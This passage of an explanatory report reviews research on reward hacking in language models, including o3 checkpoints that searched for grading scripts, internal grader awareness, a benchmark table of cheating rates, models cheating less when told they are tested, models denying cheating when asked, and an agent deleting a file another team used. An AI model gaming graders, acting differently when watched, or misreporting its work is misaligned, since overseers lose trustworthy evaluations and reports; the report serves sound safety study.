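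The documents described a grader for verifiable tasks, so the results suggest that outcome-based training doesn't prevent reward-seeking. They don't show whether a learned reward would have been better or worse, because the team had no matching o3 run with a different reward. The team had a cleaner comparison for gpt-oss-120b, where training the model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

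Reward-seeking could make the errors of any reward more harmful, because a policy that reasons about its grader might produce an exploit much sooner than one that has to find it by chance. Højmark and colleagues did not test this, but their paper describes o3 checkpoints that looked for a grading script and adapted their code to it.

The paper also reviews reports on other models. Anthropic found that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than the monitor's signals alone because it shows that the representation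 affected the model's behaviour.

Developers can penalise hacks that a monitor detects, but the penalty adds a learned reward to the original one. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that the policy may learn hacks that the monitor misses. They instead confine what the policy learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. This has worked so far with small models and simple monitors.

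### Hacking rates of released models

Outside testers can't usually see a model's training, but they can give the finished model tasks with tempting shortcuts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, includes a benchmark of 25 such scenarios. The table gives the average share of runs in which a model cheated. Its figures come directly from the tracker and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which reports figures from the tracker.

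| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

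Small differences in the table mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

The benchmark defines reward hacking broadly, to include both tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary to finish a job. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using. That is bad behaviour, but it doesn't have to come from a flaw in a training reward.

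Readers also can't tell from the ranking which reward a developer used, because a low rate could come from better outcome checks, a better reward model, penalties for cheating or safety training at the end. Knowing the developer doesn't help much either, since Google DeepMind's models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon probably differ in size, data and tuning as well as reward.

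Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's benchmark, but their results differed in another test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an exploratory post, reports average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment, adding a line to the prompt to tell the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A low score may therefore partly reflect the model's ability to recognise a test.

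*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Simple changes to the environments cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% of its original level, implying a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success did not decline. Since the models stayed the same, the opportunity to cheat must explain much of the difference.

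Less systematic reports also suggest that the problem is widespread. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers exploiting bugs in scoring code. When asked, the models acknowledged that this was not what users wanted. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

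OpenAI's latest models have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's table. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model in the same line, warns that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.
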